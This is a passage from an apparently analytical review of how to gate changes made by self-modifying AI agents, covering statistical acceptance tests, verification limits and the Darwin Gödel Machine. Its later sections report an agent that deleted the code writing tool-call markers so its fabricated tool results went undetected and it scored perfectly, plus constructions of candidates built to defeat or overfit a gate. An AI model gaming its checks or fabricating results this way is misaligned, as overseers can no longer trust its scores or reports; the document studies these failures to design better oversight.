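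The method depends heavily on the assumption that the new situation is no worse than the old one. For the change of season, the 90% figure has some support from weather and traffic data, which in the example put difficult scenarios at 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave changes to it for future work. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), earlier research in the same tradition covers replacing an old system with a new one, but only when evidence suggests the new one is no worse. It isn't obvious that an agent's own edits should be presumed no worse. About a quarter of the rules that Tayebati and colleagues replayed fixed their target but damaged something else. A shop could use its own records of this kind to choose a figure, if future edits resemble past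 ones.

Another response is to keep each change small and limit which requests it affects. Suppose a new rule concerns late parcels, which make up 5% of requests, and an ordinary program adds the rule to the model's input only when the order record shows a late parcel. For the other 95% of requests, the model receives the same input as before, so the old tests still apply. The shop can then use all 300 of its new tests on late parcels. If all are clean, the violation rate for late parcels is at most about 1%, which adds at most about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. Getting an equally tight bound from random requests would take 6,000 clean tests.

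This assumes the rule can't affect anything outside its 5%. If the agent reads one long rule file every time, a line about parcels may influence how it treats a question about coats. The agent might also store what it did under the rule in its memory. Littlewood and Strigini accept improvement by small steps only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways and each step stays in use long enough to build up a convincing record. They also report that in some large systems the benefit of further fixes shrinks until a fix is as likely to do harm as good.

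Observation can also continue after release, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes for aircraft. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas a successful type may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime. Nobody can justify confidence in the whole lifetime at the start, but the regulator needs only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without failure then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

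This approach works only if clean early flights are evidence against faults that would appear later, which again depends on the starting belief. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen 1,000 clean flights can expect the next 100 to be clean with 91% probability. If each later period is also a tenth as long as the record so far, it has the same chance of staying clean. But reaching a million flights takes 73 such periods, and the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is one in 1,000. The 2014 argument avoids this problem because it starts from a substantial probability, based on how engineers built and checked the software, that the software has no faults at all. Few people would claim that for a language model. Observing a system in use also works only if failures are noticed, the early ones are tolerable and the version stays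 fixed. A shop could meet the last condition by letting its agent change only once a month. It would then learn more about each version, but the agent would improve more slowly.

### Is behaviour the right thing to measure?

Everything so far concerns what a version does now. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that this is the wrong target for a system that changes how it learns, because such a system could behave well on every test while becoming harder to correct. They call the missing property *teachability*, which means that after any changes the system is permitted to make, it can still take in new human corrections and apply them in later decisions.

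A self-modifying system may become harder to correct in several ways. It may stop representing a concept, such as consent, that doesn't help it earn reward, and then be unable to use corrections about consent. It may give corrections less weight when it learns. Or it may come to reject changes that would make it easier to correct. Any of these can be a side effect of a change that raises reward, even if the system isn't resisting people on purpose.

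The refund agent could do something similar with one line in its rule file, an instruction to follow customer ratings when they conflict with staff advice. If no current test contains such a conflict, the agent still passes all 300 tests. The problem appears a week later, when staff tell the agent to stop refunding opened cosmetics and it keeps refunding them because customers like it.

The paper's experimental support is thin. The researchers trained small models on an artificial classification task, giving some a set amount of training and others 2.4 times as much. The two groups scored about the same, 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave every model the same correction and measured how much each improved on unseen examples. The improvement was 0.0050 for the models with less training and 0.0044 for the others, with reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. The difference is in the predicted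 direction but small compared with the spreads, and none of the models modified itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin describe the study as a toy illustration and don't offer it as evidence about deployed systems.

Their argument doesn't depend on the experiment, though, because a test of what an agent does today isn't a test of how it will respond to a correction next week. The contrast in the title seems overstated, because several of the tests they propose also measure behaviour. One applies a fixed set of corrections to the system and measures how much its decisions change. Another checks whether it can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a set number of examples. The shop could test a copy of the agent this way by adding a new staff instruction and sending 300 varied requests to which the instruction applies. If the copy follows it every time, the 3/n bound also applies to how often the copy would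 fail to follow instructions of that kind.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin would have the gate reject any change that takes such a score below a minimum, even if the change improves performance, and they want the gate itself outside the system's control. They agree that hard limits on actions are often the best immediate protection. The shop has less need of the extra test if staff can overwrite the rule file and restore an earlier version, because they can then correct the agent whether or not it learns from advice. The test matters more for a system that retrains its own weights, since its owners may have no direct way to correct it except by teaching it.

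### Scores and descendants

A version's current score can also be a poor guide to its successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) both build a family tree of coding agents. They choose which agent to modify next largely by its score on coding tasks, on the assumption that a better programmer will produce better successors.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using completed runs of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. For every agent with descendants, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best score any of its descendants reached. On two sets of coding tasks, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA and 0.29 and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A correlation of 0.44 means that an agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's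 score, and a correlation of 0.27 means that it accounts for less than a tenth.

Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tasks the whole clade has passed by the number it has attempted. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore rank highly if its descendants do well. This estimate correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63, after the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate couldn't include the result it was meant to predict.

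Part of the gap may come from how success was measured. An early agent usually has a low score but many descendants, so there are more chances that one of them does very well. That would weaken the link between an agent's own score and its best descendant's, even if agents that were good at programming tended to produce better successors. The advantage in final results was also modest. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%, so the first two differ by two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, however.

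These experiments measured programming skill, not whether descendants kept a required property. Still, it would be surprising if a clean safety record predicted future versions much better than programming scores do. A supervisor could use the same method by recording gate results by line of descent and testing a candidate more heavily when its relatives have often failed. The 3/n bound would still have to come from tests of the candidate itself.

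## Errors that build up over many changes

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of the harmful changes it tests. The shop might tolerate that risk for a single change. But if the refund agent proposes 100 harmful changes and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that the gate rejects them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore about 99.4%, and on average it accepts five.

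Errors can build up in the shop's system even when most proposals are good. An agent that edits its rule file after every conversation could make 1,000 proposals in a day. If one in ten is harmful, about 100 of those proposals would be harmful.

### Four causes

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) describes three ways a self-improving system comes to accept false improvements. Research on drug approval adds a fourth.

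The optimizer's curse affects any gate that picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. Suppose eight candidates each handle 95% of requests correctly, the same as the incumbent, and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 requests, the best of the eight will score nearly 98 on average. A team that looks only at that score will see an improvement of almost three points, even though the winner is no better than the incumbent.

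Even with one candidate per round, more rounds of testing make it more likely that some harmful change will pass by chance, as in the 99.4% calculation. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. If 100 tests share a total of 5%, each may accept a harmful change only 0.05% of the time, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance to at most 5%.

Both problems would occur even if every round used new test requests. Reusing the same requests causes a third, because the candidates come to fit them. Suppose the incumbent fails 15 of 300 stored requests, and the agent can see which ones. It could write 15 narrow rules, each triggered by details of one stored request, such as a green scarf sent to a particular street. The new version would win on 15 requests and lose on none. A version that was no better than the incumbent, and hadn't been fitted to the test set, would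 have a one in 32,768 chance of a result that good. Yet real customers would notice almost no difference. Even without cheating, an agent that keeps whichever edits raise the score gradually fits the test set in the same way. Dividing the permitted error doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation is valid only if the candidates were chosen without looking at the test results.

A system can also get worse even when every decision follows the gate's rule. Many gates accept a new version that is only slightly worse than the current one. If the limit is one percentage point and each of 20 accepted changes lowers the agent's success rate by just under that, the rate falls from 95% to just over 75%. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last approved one.

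Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied the same danger for medical software that learns, in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). In their simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval policies with no error-rate guarantees. Policies that controlled error rates limited bio-creep and had little effect on the approval of beneficial updates.

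More precise testing can't prevent creep if the rule permits small losses. The shop could also compare each candidate with the best earlier version and allow a total loss of up to one point. Twenty small losses would then together exceed the limit, even though no single one would.

### Betting against the claim that a change is harmful

A supervisor can save time by accepting a change as soon as the evidence is clear. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its error rate holds only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. Suppose the supervisor recalculates the p-value each time the candidate and the incumbent disagree on a request, and accepts the candidate when p first falls below 0.05. It would accept a candidate that is no better than the incumbent about 10% of the time within the first 20 disagreements, and that rate would keep rising with further disagreements.

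An *e-value* avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The supervisor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the candidate is equal to or worse than the incumbent. Each time the two versions disagree, the supervisor stakes half its money on the candidate being right. A win multiplies its money by 1.5, and a loss halves it.

If the claim is true, the candidate wins at most half of the disagreements, so the amount of money, which is the e-value, doesn't grow on average: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If the candidate is better and wins most of them, the money can grow quickly. Eight wins in a row turn $1 into about $25.60, and 11 wins with two losses turn it into about $21.60.

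A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that if the claim is true, one dollar has at most a one in 20 chance of *ever* growing to 20. The supervisor can therefore check its money after every request and accept the candidate when the money reaches 20 dollars, and the false-acceptance rate stays at or below 5%. It can also extend the test for a promising candidate or abandon a poor one. It may change the stake between bets, as long as it chooses each stake before seeing the next result.

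This flexibility means the betting test needs more wins to accept a candidate. An ordinary test at the 5% level, with the number of disagreements fixed beforehand, can accept one after five wins in a row, but the betting test needs eight. Staking 90% of the money would reduce that to five, but a single loss would then wipe out nine-tenths of it.

### What three gates guarantee

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compare their own gate, TRUST, with two earlier ones. Wu and colleagues proposed the Statistical Gödel Machine in 2025, which replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. Shawn proposed PACE in 2026, which runs a betting test on each candidate. The three gates limit different quantities:

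| Gate | What it limits | Effect of a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | the chance of a false acceptance in one round | over 100 harmful proposals, the chance of at least one false acceptance can still be 99.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run | at least 95% of runs have no false acceptance |
| TRUST | the average share of accepted changes that are unacceptably worse | a run with 100 accepted changes may include about five bad ones |

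The right limit depends partly on whether the shop can undo a change. If one bad change could expose every customer's address, the shop would want to limit the chance of even one false acceptance. If it can restore the old rule file within minutes, a small share of bad changes may be acceptable in exchange for faster improvement.

The Statistical Gödel Machine has a total error budget for the run and gives later tests smaller shares. According to Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, test number t receives

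δ(t) = δ₀ / (t · H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B,

δ₀ is the total budget and B is the planned number of tests. With a budget of 0.05 and 100 planned tests, the first test receives about 0.0096 and the last about 0.000096. In the betting test, the candidate would need 12 wins in a row on the first test and 23 on the last.

A self-modifying agent may have no planned number of tests, so Sengupta uses a schedule whose shares add up to the budget over an endless series. The k-th confirmation test receives δ₀ / (3.39 · k · ln²(k + 1)), which leaves the hundredth test an error allowance of only about seven millionths. Replacing 3.39 with 2 would make the shares add up to 1.69 times the budget and break the guarantee.

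TRUST becomes less strict as it accepts more changes. In the main experiment its budget was 0.30 over 30 rounds. With equal spending, the permitted error in a round is

0.01 × (1 + the number of changes accepted so far),

up to a fixed maximum. The first candidate must turn one dollar into 100. After four acceptances, the next needs only 20, because one mistake would be a smaller share of the accepted changes. A language model can shift more of the budget towards candidates that look promising. Its advice may be poor without affecting the guarantee, because the gate sets each round's limit before it runs the tests and never spends more than the total.

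Gao and colleagues tested the gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They ran each combination of benchmark and model for 30 rounds with five random seeds. A greedy gate accepted any candidate that scored higher on the validation examples. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted did not improve the score on 300 held-out examples. TRUST reduced this share to 2.78%.

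PACE did at least as well on this measure, with an average of about 1.1%. The reported averages and spreads imply that TRUST accepted inferior changes in two of its 30 runs and PACE in one, a difference too small to show which method is better at rejecting them. TRUST improved the agents more, by 24.8 points on average compared with 22.4 for PACE. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no changes at all, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

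The greedy gate improved the agents by 23.6 points on average, only about one point less than TRUST, and it finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six settings. Although it accepted many inferior changes, it also accepted between 38% and 60% of the real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points in the greedy runs and 0.05 in the TRUST runs. A company that cared only about the final average score would therefore gain little from TRUST, but it would gain more if its customers used every intermediate version.

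TRUST's guarantee is also weaker than the 2.78% suggests. In these experiments, the guarantee was only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes would lose ten percentage points or more. TRUST could accept five changes that each lost nine points, and none would count as a violation, so the guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep. It also relies on the assumption that a change that really loses ten points will still show an average loss of at least eight on reused examples. Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating from data how much reuse can inflate a score.

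### Returning only the decision

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to handle reused tests without such an assumption. The program that proposes changes can use a separate development set without limit. After running its own test set, the gate returns only which candidate it accepted, if any, without scores or a list of failed requests.

This helps because, with the agent's random choices fixed, somebody could in principle list, before opening the test set, what the agent would propose after every possible sequence of decisions. Every comparison on the list is therefore an ordinary test of a candidate that nobody fitted to the test requests. The real run follows one path through the list, so an error budget that covers every comparison on the list also covers that path. If the agent also received scores, the list would have to include every possible sequence of scores and would be far longer.

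Let α be the total error budget, K the number of candidates in each round, t the current round and p the number of changes accepted so far. Sun and colleagues give each comparison the budget

δ = α · w · v / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)], with w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)].

There are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the earlier rounds in which the gate accepted something, and K^p ways to choose the candidates it accepted. The remaining factor of K accounts for the K candidates in the current round. The weights w and v spread the budget over all rounds and all possible numbers of acceptances.

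Half of each comparison's budget can go to the sign test, which counts wins and losses as the SAGE gate does. The other half pays for a lower estimate of how much the change improves the system. The gate adds up these estimates to give a minimum for the total improvement, which also guards against creep. For a total budget of 0.05 and eight candidates a round, the figures are:

| | Round 1, nothing accepted yet | Round 10, two changes accepted |
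|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 1/2 | 1/110 |
| Weight v | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Possible histories | 1 | 36 × 64 = 2,304 |
| Comparisons to cover | 8 | 18,432 |
| Budget for one comparison | 0.0016 | 0.0000000021 |
| Half for the sign test | 0.00078 | 0.0000000010 |
| Wins needed without a loss | 11 | 30 |

Eleven wins without a loss have a probability of 1/2¹¹, or 0.00049, if the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Ten wins have a probability of 0.00098, which is just above the limit.

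The shop's 100 test requests would be too few here. If the incumbent fails 5% of requests, it fails about five of the 100, so even a perfect candidate could win only about five times. The shop would need about 220 requests for a perfect candidate to win 11 times on average, and about 600 for it to win 30 times. Realistic candidates would need many more. If two versions disagree on 5% of requests, the paper's formula implies that a test set of 10,000 can reliably detect gains as small as about 0.8 percentage points in round 1 and 1.4 in round 10.

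For the experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeatedly modified a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a patch of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals a round. The researchers judged every accepted change on 50,000 examples that no gate had used. These are the results for a reused test set of 2,000 examples:

| Gate | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
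|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Budget divided equally among all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

With 10,000 examples, REUSE again made no false acceptances. Its final gain was 7.19 points, the same as for the gate that picked the highest score and slightly less than the 7.23 points for the gate similar to PACE.

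These results support REUSE's guarantee, but they don't show that counting histories was necessary. Dividing the budget equally also prevented false acceptances, although that method has no protection against candidates fitted to the test set. With 2,000 examples, REUSE accepted more changes than equal division, which is odd because its formula is usually stricter. Dividing 0.05 among 1,600 tests requires 15 wins without a loss, while REUSE with eight tested candidates requires 17 in round 2 if it accepted a change in round 1. The formula alone therefore can't explain the difference. Different candidates may have reached the two gates, or REUSE may have screened its candidates on the development set first, which the paper allows and which reduces K to 1.

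Secrecy also makes an agent harder to repair. Tang and colleagues' system uses failed probes to narrow a rule and then tests the rule again. This would violate REUSE's conditions if the probes came from the reused test set. The shop could keep two collections of old requests, one for showing the agent its mistakes and one for deciding which changes to keep, but it would then need more requests in total.

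### When a change alters the tasks it is judged on

All these guarantees assume that the tasks come from the same source before and after the change. But the refund agent's edits could alter the requests it receives. For example, its new late-parcel rule might attract false reports of late parcels, and handle those badly even if it does well on last month's requests.

Sengupta proposes a gate that allows for this. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, scores each result from 0 to 1, and calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average gain. Then it subtracts a penalty:

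corrected bound = lower bound on the gain − ε · W.

W measures how far the distribution of scores has moved, and ε is how strongly the operator expects changes to the agent to alter its tasks. If the lower bound is 0.05, W is 0.08 and ε is 0.5, the corrected bound is 0.01. The gate accepts the candidate if the corrected bound is no lower than a small permitted loss.

ε is hard to choose, and Sengupta leaves it to the operator because no known method estimates it during use with a guarantee on the estimate. The penalty also grows when the candidate's scores improve. W is always at least the difference between the two average scores, so if ε is 1 or more, the corrected bound can't be positive, however good the candidate is. W compares scores on the same tasks, so it gives no direct information about dishonest customers who haven't yet heard of the new rule.

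The individual statistical tools have proven guarantees, but Sengupta calls it an open conjecture that these still hold when the agent generates its own changes and alters its own tasks. The experiments don't settle this. Sengupta left the gate out of the full system's live runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other controllers combined.

In its only separate run, on 52 software-repair tasks, the gate accepted no edits. The agent still solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in the control run, which had no active algorithms. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. If chance can produce a gain of seven tasks, a single run can't establish a gain of five, which weakens the paper's main result for the same model, in which the full system solved 34.

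### Can a gate allow unlimited improvement at limited risk?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that many gates can't allow a system to keep improving indefinitely without accumulating risk. The paper considers an endless series of changes and sets two conditions:

- The false-acceptance rates for all the changes add up to a finite number.
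- The acceptance rates for safe changes add up to infinity.

A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second. A gate with a constant 5% false-acceptance rate fails the first, because adding 0.05 forever gives a total that grows without limit. The gate must therefore become stricter over time without rejecting nearly every safe change.

Scrivens distinguishes two kinds of gate. A *classifier* measures some features of a change and predicts whether it is safe. A *verifier* accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. A classifier makes errors when safe and unsafe changes can have similar features. The table assumes that the features of safe changes follow one bell curve and those of unsafe changes follow another, with centres one standard deviation apart.

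| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted, at best |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| one in a million | 0.009% |

Scrivens's main theorem generalizes this relationship. If the two kinds of change overlap enough, the acceptance rate for safe changes is at most C · δ^β, where δ is the false-acceptance rate, C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for the n-th change, with p above 1, both rates have finite sums over all changes. The classifier therefore meets the first condition but fails the second.

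The theorem doesn't cover a false-acceptance rate that falls more slowly, as 1/(n · ln²n), but still has a finite sum. At that rate, the best possible classifier can meet both conditions. Another theorem limits how fast the acceptance rates for safe changes can add up. With the bell curves above and a total risk of 1, their sum is at most 33 over 10,000 changes and 87 over a million. The limit keeps rising, so unlimited improvement remains possible but becomes extremely slow.

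The amount of evidence behind each decision matters more for a testing supervisor. The theorem assumes that the overlap doesn't shrink indefinitely, but running more tests reduces it. Suppose good versions fail 5% of requests, harmful ones fail 8%, and the gate accepts a version that fails no more than 6.5% of fresh, independent test requests. About 8,500 tests keep the false-acceptance rate for the thousandth change at or below one in a million, and about 17,000 keep it at or below one in a trillion for the millionth. A gate that increases its testing at this rate accepts nearly every good version, and its false-acceptance rates still add up to a finite total. This is consistent with the theorem, because the growing number of tests breaks its assumption. The approach requires a clear gap between the failure rates of good and harmful versions, since no practical test separates 4.99% from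 5.01%.

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version known to be safe and accepts any new version whose weights are close enough to it. For a simulated robot that must avoid obstacles, let m be the smallest distance between its path and an obstacle, and let L be the most that a weight change of size 1 can move the path. If the new weights are less than m/L away from the old ones, the path moves by less than m and the robot stays clear. This proof covers only the routes used to measure m, and it fails if L is underestimated.

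The verifier meets both conditions partly because Scrivens defines them by counting accepted safe changes, whether or not those changes improve anything. A system could satisfy them by making tiny, useless changes near its starting point forever. To move further away, it has to use some slower method to establish that a new version is safe, then start again from that version.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports that 18 classifier gates all failed the two conditions on a robot controller with 240 parameters. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a classifier with a constant false-acceptance rate fails by definition, and many of these classifiers could barely tell safe changes from unsafe ones. One accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones.

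The verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes to the same controller with no false acceptances, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. In a comparison using changes as large as the classifiers', it accepted none. The permitted distance also shrank as the networks grew. With mathematically proven bounds, it fell from 0.009 for a controller with 84 parameters to 0.00003 for one with 17,408.

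Repeatedly checking a new version and using it as the next starting point allowed larger improvements. A simulated arm's reward rose by 4.31 points over ten such steps, with no false acceptances. When Scrivens added obstacles, the safety margin in the example run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and progress nearly stopped. One of the five runs with obstacles had six false acceptances in 400 checks. These experiments used estimates of L, and an estimate that is too low makes the verifier accept unsafe changes.

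Scrivens also had only estimates for large language models. In a test on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, of which training changed about 1.3 million, the verifier accepted 151 of 200 training steps without the slower safety check. That check used 50 adversarial prompts and the rule required a perfect score, but the final model scored 0.98. This is good reason to doubt that the guarantee held in this run, although Scrivens writes that the guarantee doesn't depend on which safety check is used.

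Scrivens wrote both papers alone. They are preprints from March 2026 and name no journal or conference that reviewed them. Scrivens acknowledges in the theory paper that the basic inequality is standard, so the doubts are mainly about what it implies for real gates.

The theorems also assume continuous changes, such as small adjustments to weights, so they don't directly cover edits to a written rule file. For the refund agent, the payment program already enforces the refund limit no matter how many edits are made, but the 95% requirement will need more testing as edits accumulate.

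## When a change can affect its own checker

More tests strengthen the evidence only while they keep measuring the same thing. A self-modifying agent can break this condition by writing a change to suit the gate that will test it, or by editing the code that produces the records a checker reads.

### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser and colleagues prove that if a gate is a program that always finishes with a verdict, it cannot be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting all of them) across all possible changes.

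Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0, even if it runs forever. The incumbent p always outputs 0, so it scores 0. The candidate q works like this:

1. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate would replace p with q.
2. If the gate would accept q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate would reject q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is better than p, so the gate isn't complete. The gate always either accepts or rejects q, so it can't be both sound and complete.

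For the first step, q needs a copy of itself to give the gate. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs, guarantees that a program can compute with its own full text. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. In the shop example, q would be a version of the refund agent that handles refunds well if the gate rejects it and badly if the gate accepts it.

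The result is close to Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed incumbent, "better than the incumbent" is such a property, so the theorem already rules out a perfect gate. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the shop's payment program, and it doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines.

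Moser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with Rice's theorem. The theorem shows only that no perfect gate exists, while their proof also gives a specific candidate that defeats the gate. They also cover an easier task, in which the supervisor only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This is also impossible, even if the supervisor can read the program that writes the proposals.

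Making the gate random doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, another program could try every possible sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of this kind. However, an agent that could predict the person's verdict could use the same trick.

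### What a gate can still guarantee

These are worst-case results, so a gate may still work well on the changes that real agents propose. A gate can also give up one of the two guarantees. If it accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, it is sound but rejects infinitely many improvements. Proving that q beats p can require proving that p never outputs 1, perhaps because p runs forever, and no proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

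The other option is to judge programs by a *bounded score*, which counts only what they do within a time limit. The gate runs each program until the limit and compares the results, so it is always right about the bounded score. The contradictory candidate q fails under this rule because it would have to run the gate to get the verdict, and the gate runs q for the full time limit. q therefore can't finish in time and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it.

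But the bounded score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which this happens at every step. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Right within the limit (bounded score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

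Each change speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The gate detects only the speedup, because it was already counting the other task as a failure. With 2k tasks, k such changes raise the bounded score from 0 to k and halve the true score, even if none of the versions has any information about the gate.

The refund agent could get worse in the same way. Suppose the supervisor stops each test after 30 seconds, and looking up a parcel's full history takes 40. A rule telling the agent to answer without the history would gain points on easy requests but replace slow correct answers with fast wrong ones. Protected cases wouldn't reveal the loss, because the supervisor never recorded the slow answers as correct. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting occasionally with a longer limit, so that the slow answers count. They don't know how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the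 timing of the retests.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let coding agents rewrite themselves and kept the results. They started with one agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights stayed fixed, but agents could change the Python code around it. Each round has five steps:

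1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent doesn't need a good score to enter the archive, but its score affects how often it becomes a parent. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *c* children that can edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

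1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + c).

An agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5 when it has no children and 0.1 when it has four. An agent with no children that solves only 30% has a weight of about 0.12, so the system would choose it slightly more often than the better agent with four children. This lets the search continue from agents that look mediocre. The line leading to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

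Testing happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, each child agent first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two attempt another 140. Only about half of the agents generated on SWE-bench could still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system:

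| How the system chose and modified agents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modified the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Used the original agent to make every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Kept only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, about seven points lower, while the original agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, since the researchers had picked the best agent by its score on the 50 tasks.

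The SWE-bench improvements seem fairly general. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one 59.5%. The Polyglot improvements transferred less well, adding just over one point with each of two other models.

The o1 model could see the benchmark's private tests while it diagnosed failures, so it could have leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the modifications and found no sign that it had. The agents also couldn't edit the program that managed the archive and chose parents. Some other systems remove part of this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit their own procedure for modifying themselves, and according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent does this by changing its code while it runs.

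### The agent that removed the markers

When the record of a task grew long, the language model in these agents sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one example, it invented a report that six tests had passed. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such reports stayed in the agent's record, so the agent later acted as if its code had passed.

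The researchers then ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this fault. To detect fabricated tool calls, ordinary code wrote special markers into the record each time a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Agents could score up to 1 for having no detected fabrication, and up to 2 if they also used tools in every call to the model. Each agent attempted three tasks.

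One agent scored 1.67 honestly. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The detector then had no markers to find, so the model could keep fabricating undetected.

The agent's perfect score, the highest in the run, did not reveal the deletion. The researchers found it by reading the agent's code changes. Sakana AI credits the archive, which records every change and which agent it came from. Without that record, the researchers would have had no easy way to trace how the agent got its score.

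It isn't clear that the agent was trying to cheat. Its comment in the new code describes a switch from text markers to a "structured format", which could be ordinary tidying. But a system that favours high scores will favour a change that stops its detector from working, whatever the reason for the change. Three tasks are also a small sample. Even if all three had really been free of fabrication, they would only put an upper bound of about 63% on its rate.

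Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions couldn't prevent this case, because they relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. The shop's monitor avoids this weakness by taking approvals from the staff system's records.

A simple control would probably have caught the deletion. Before scoring a new version, the supervisor can have it run a harmless tool and check that the markers appear. If they don't, the detector has stopped working and a clean result can't be trusted.

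### When a component can recognise a test

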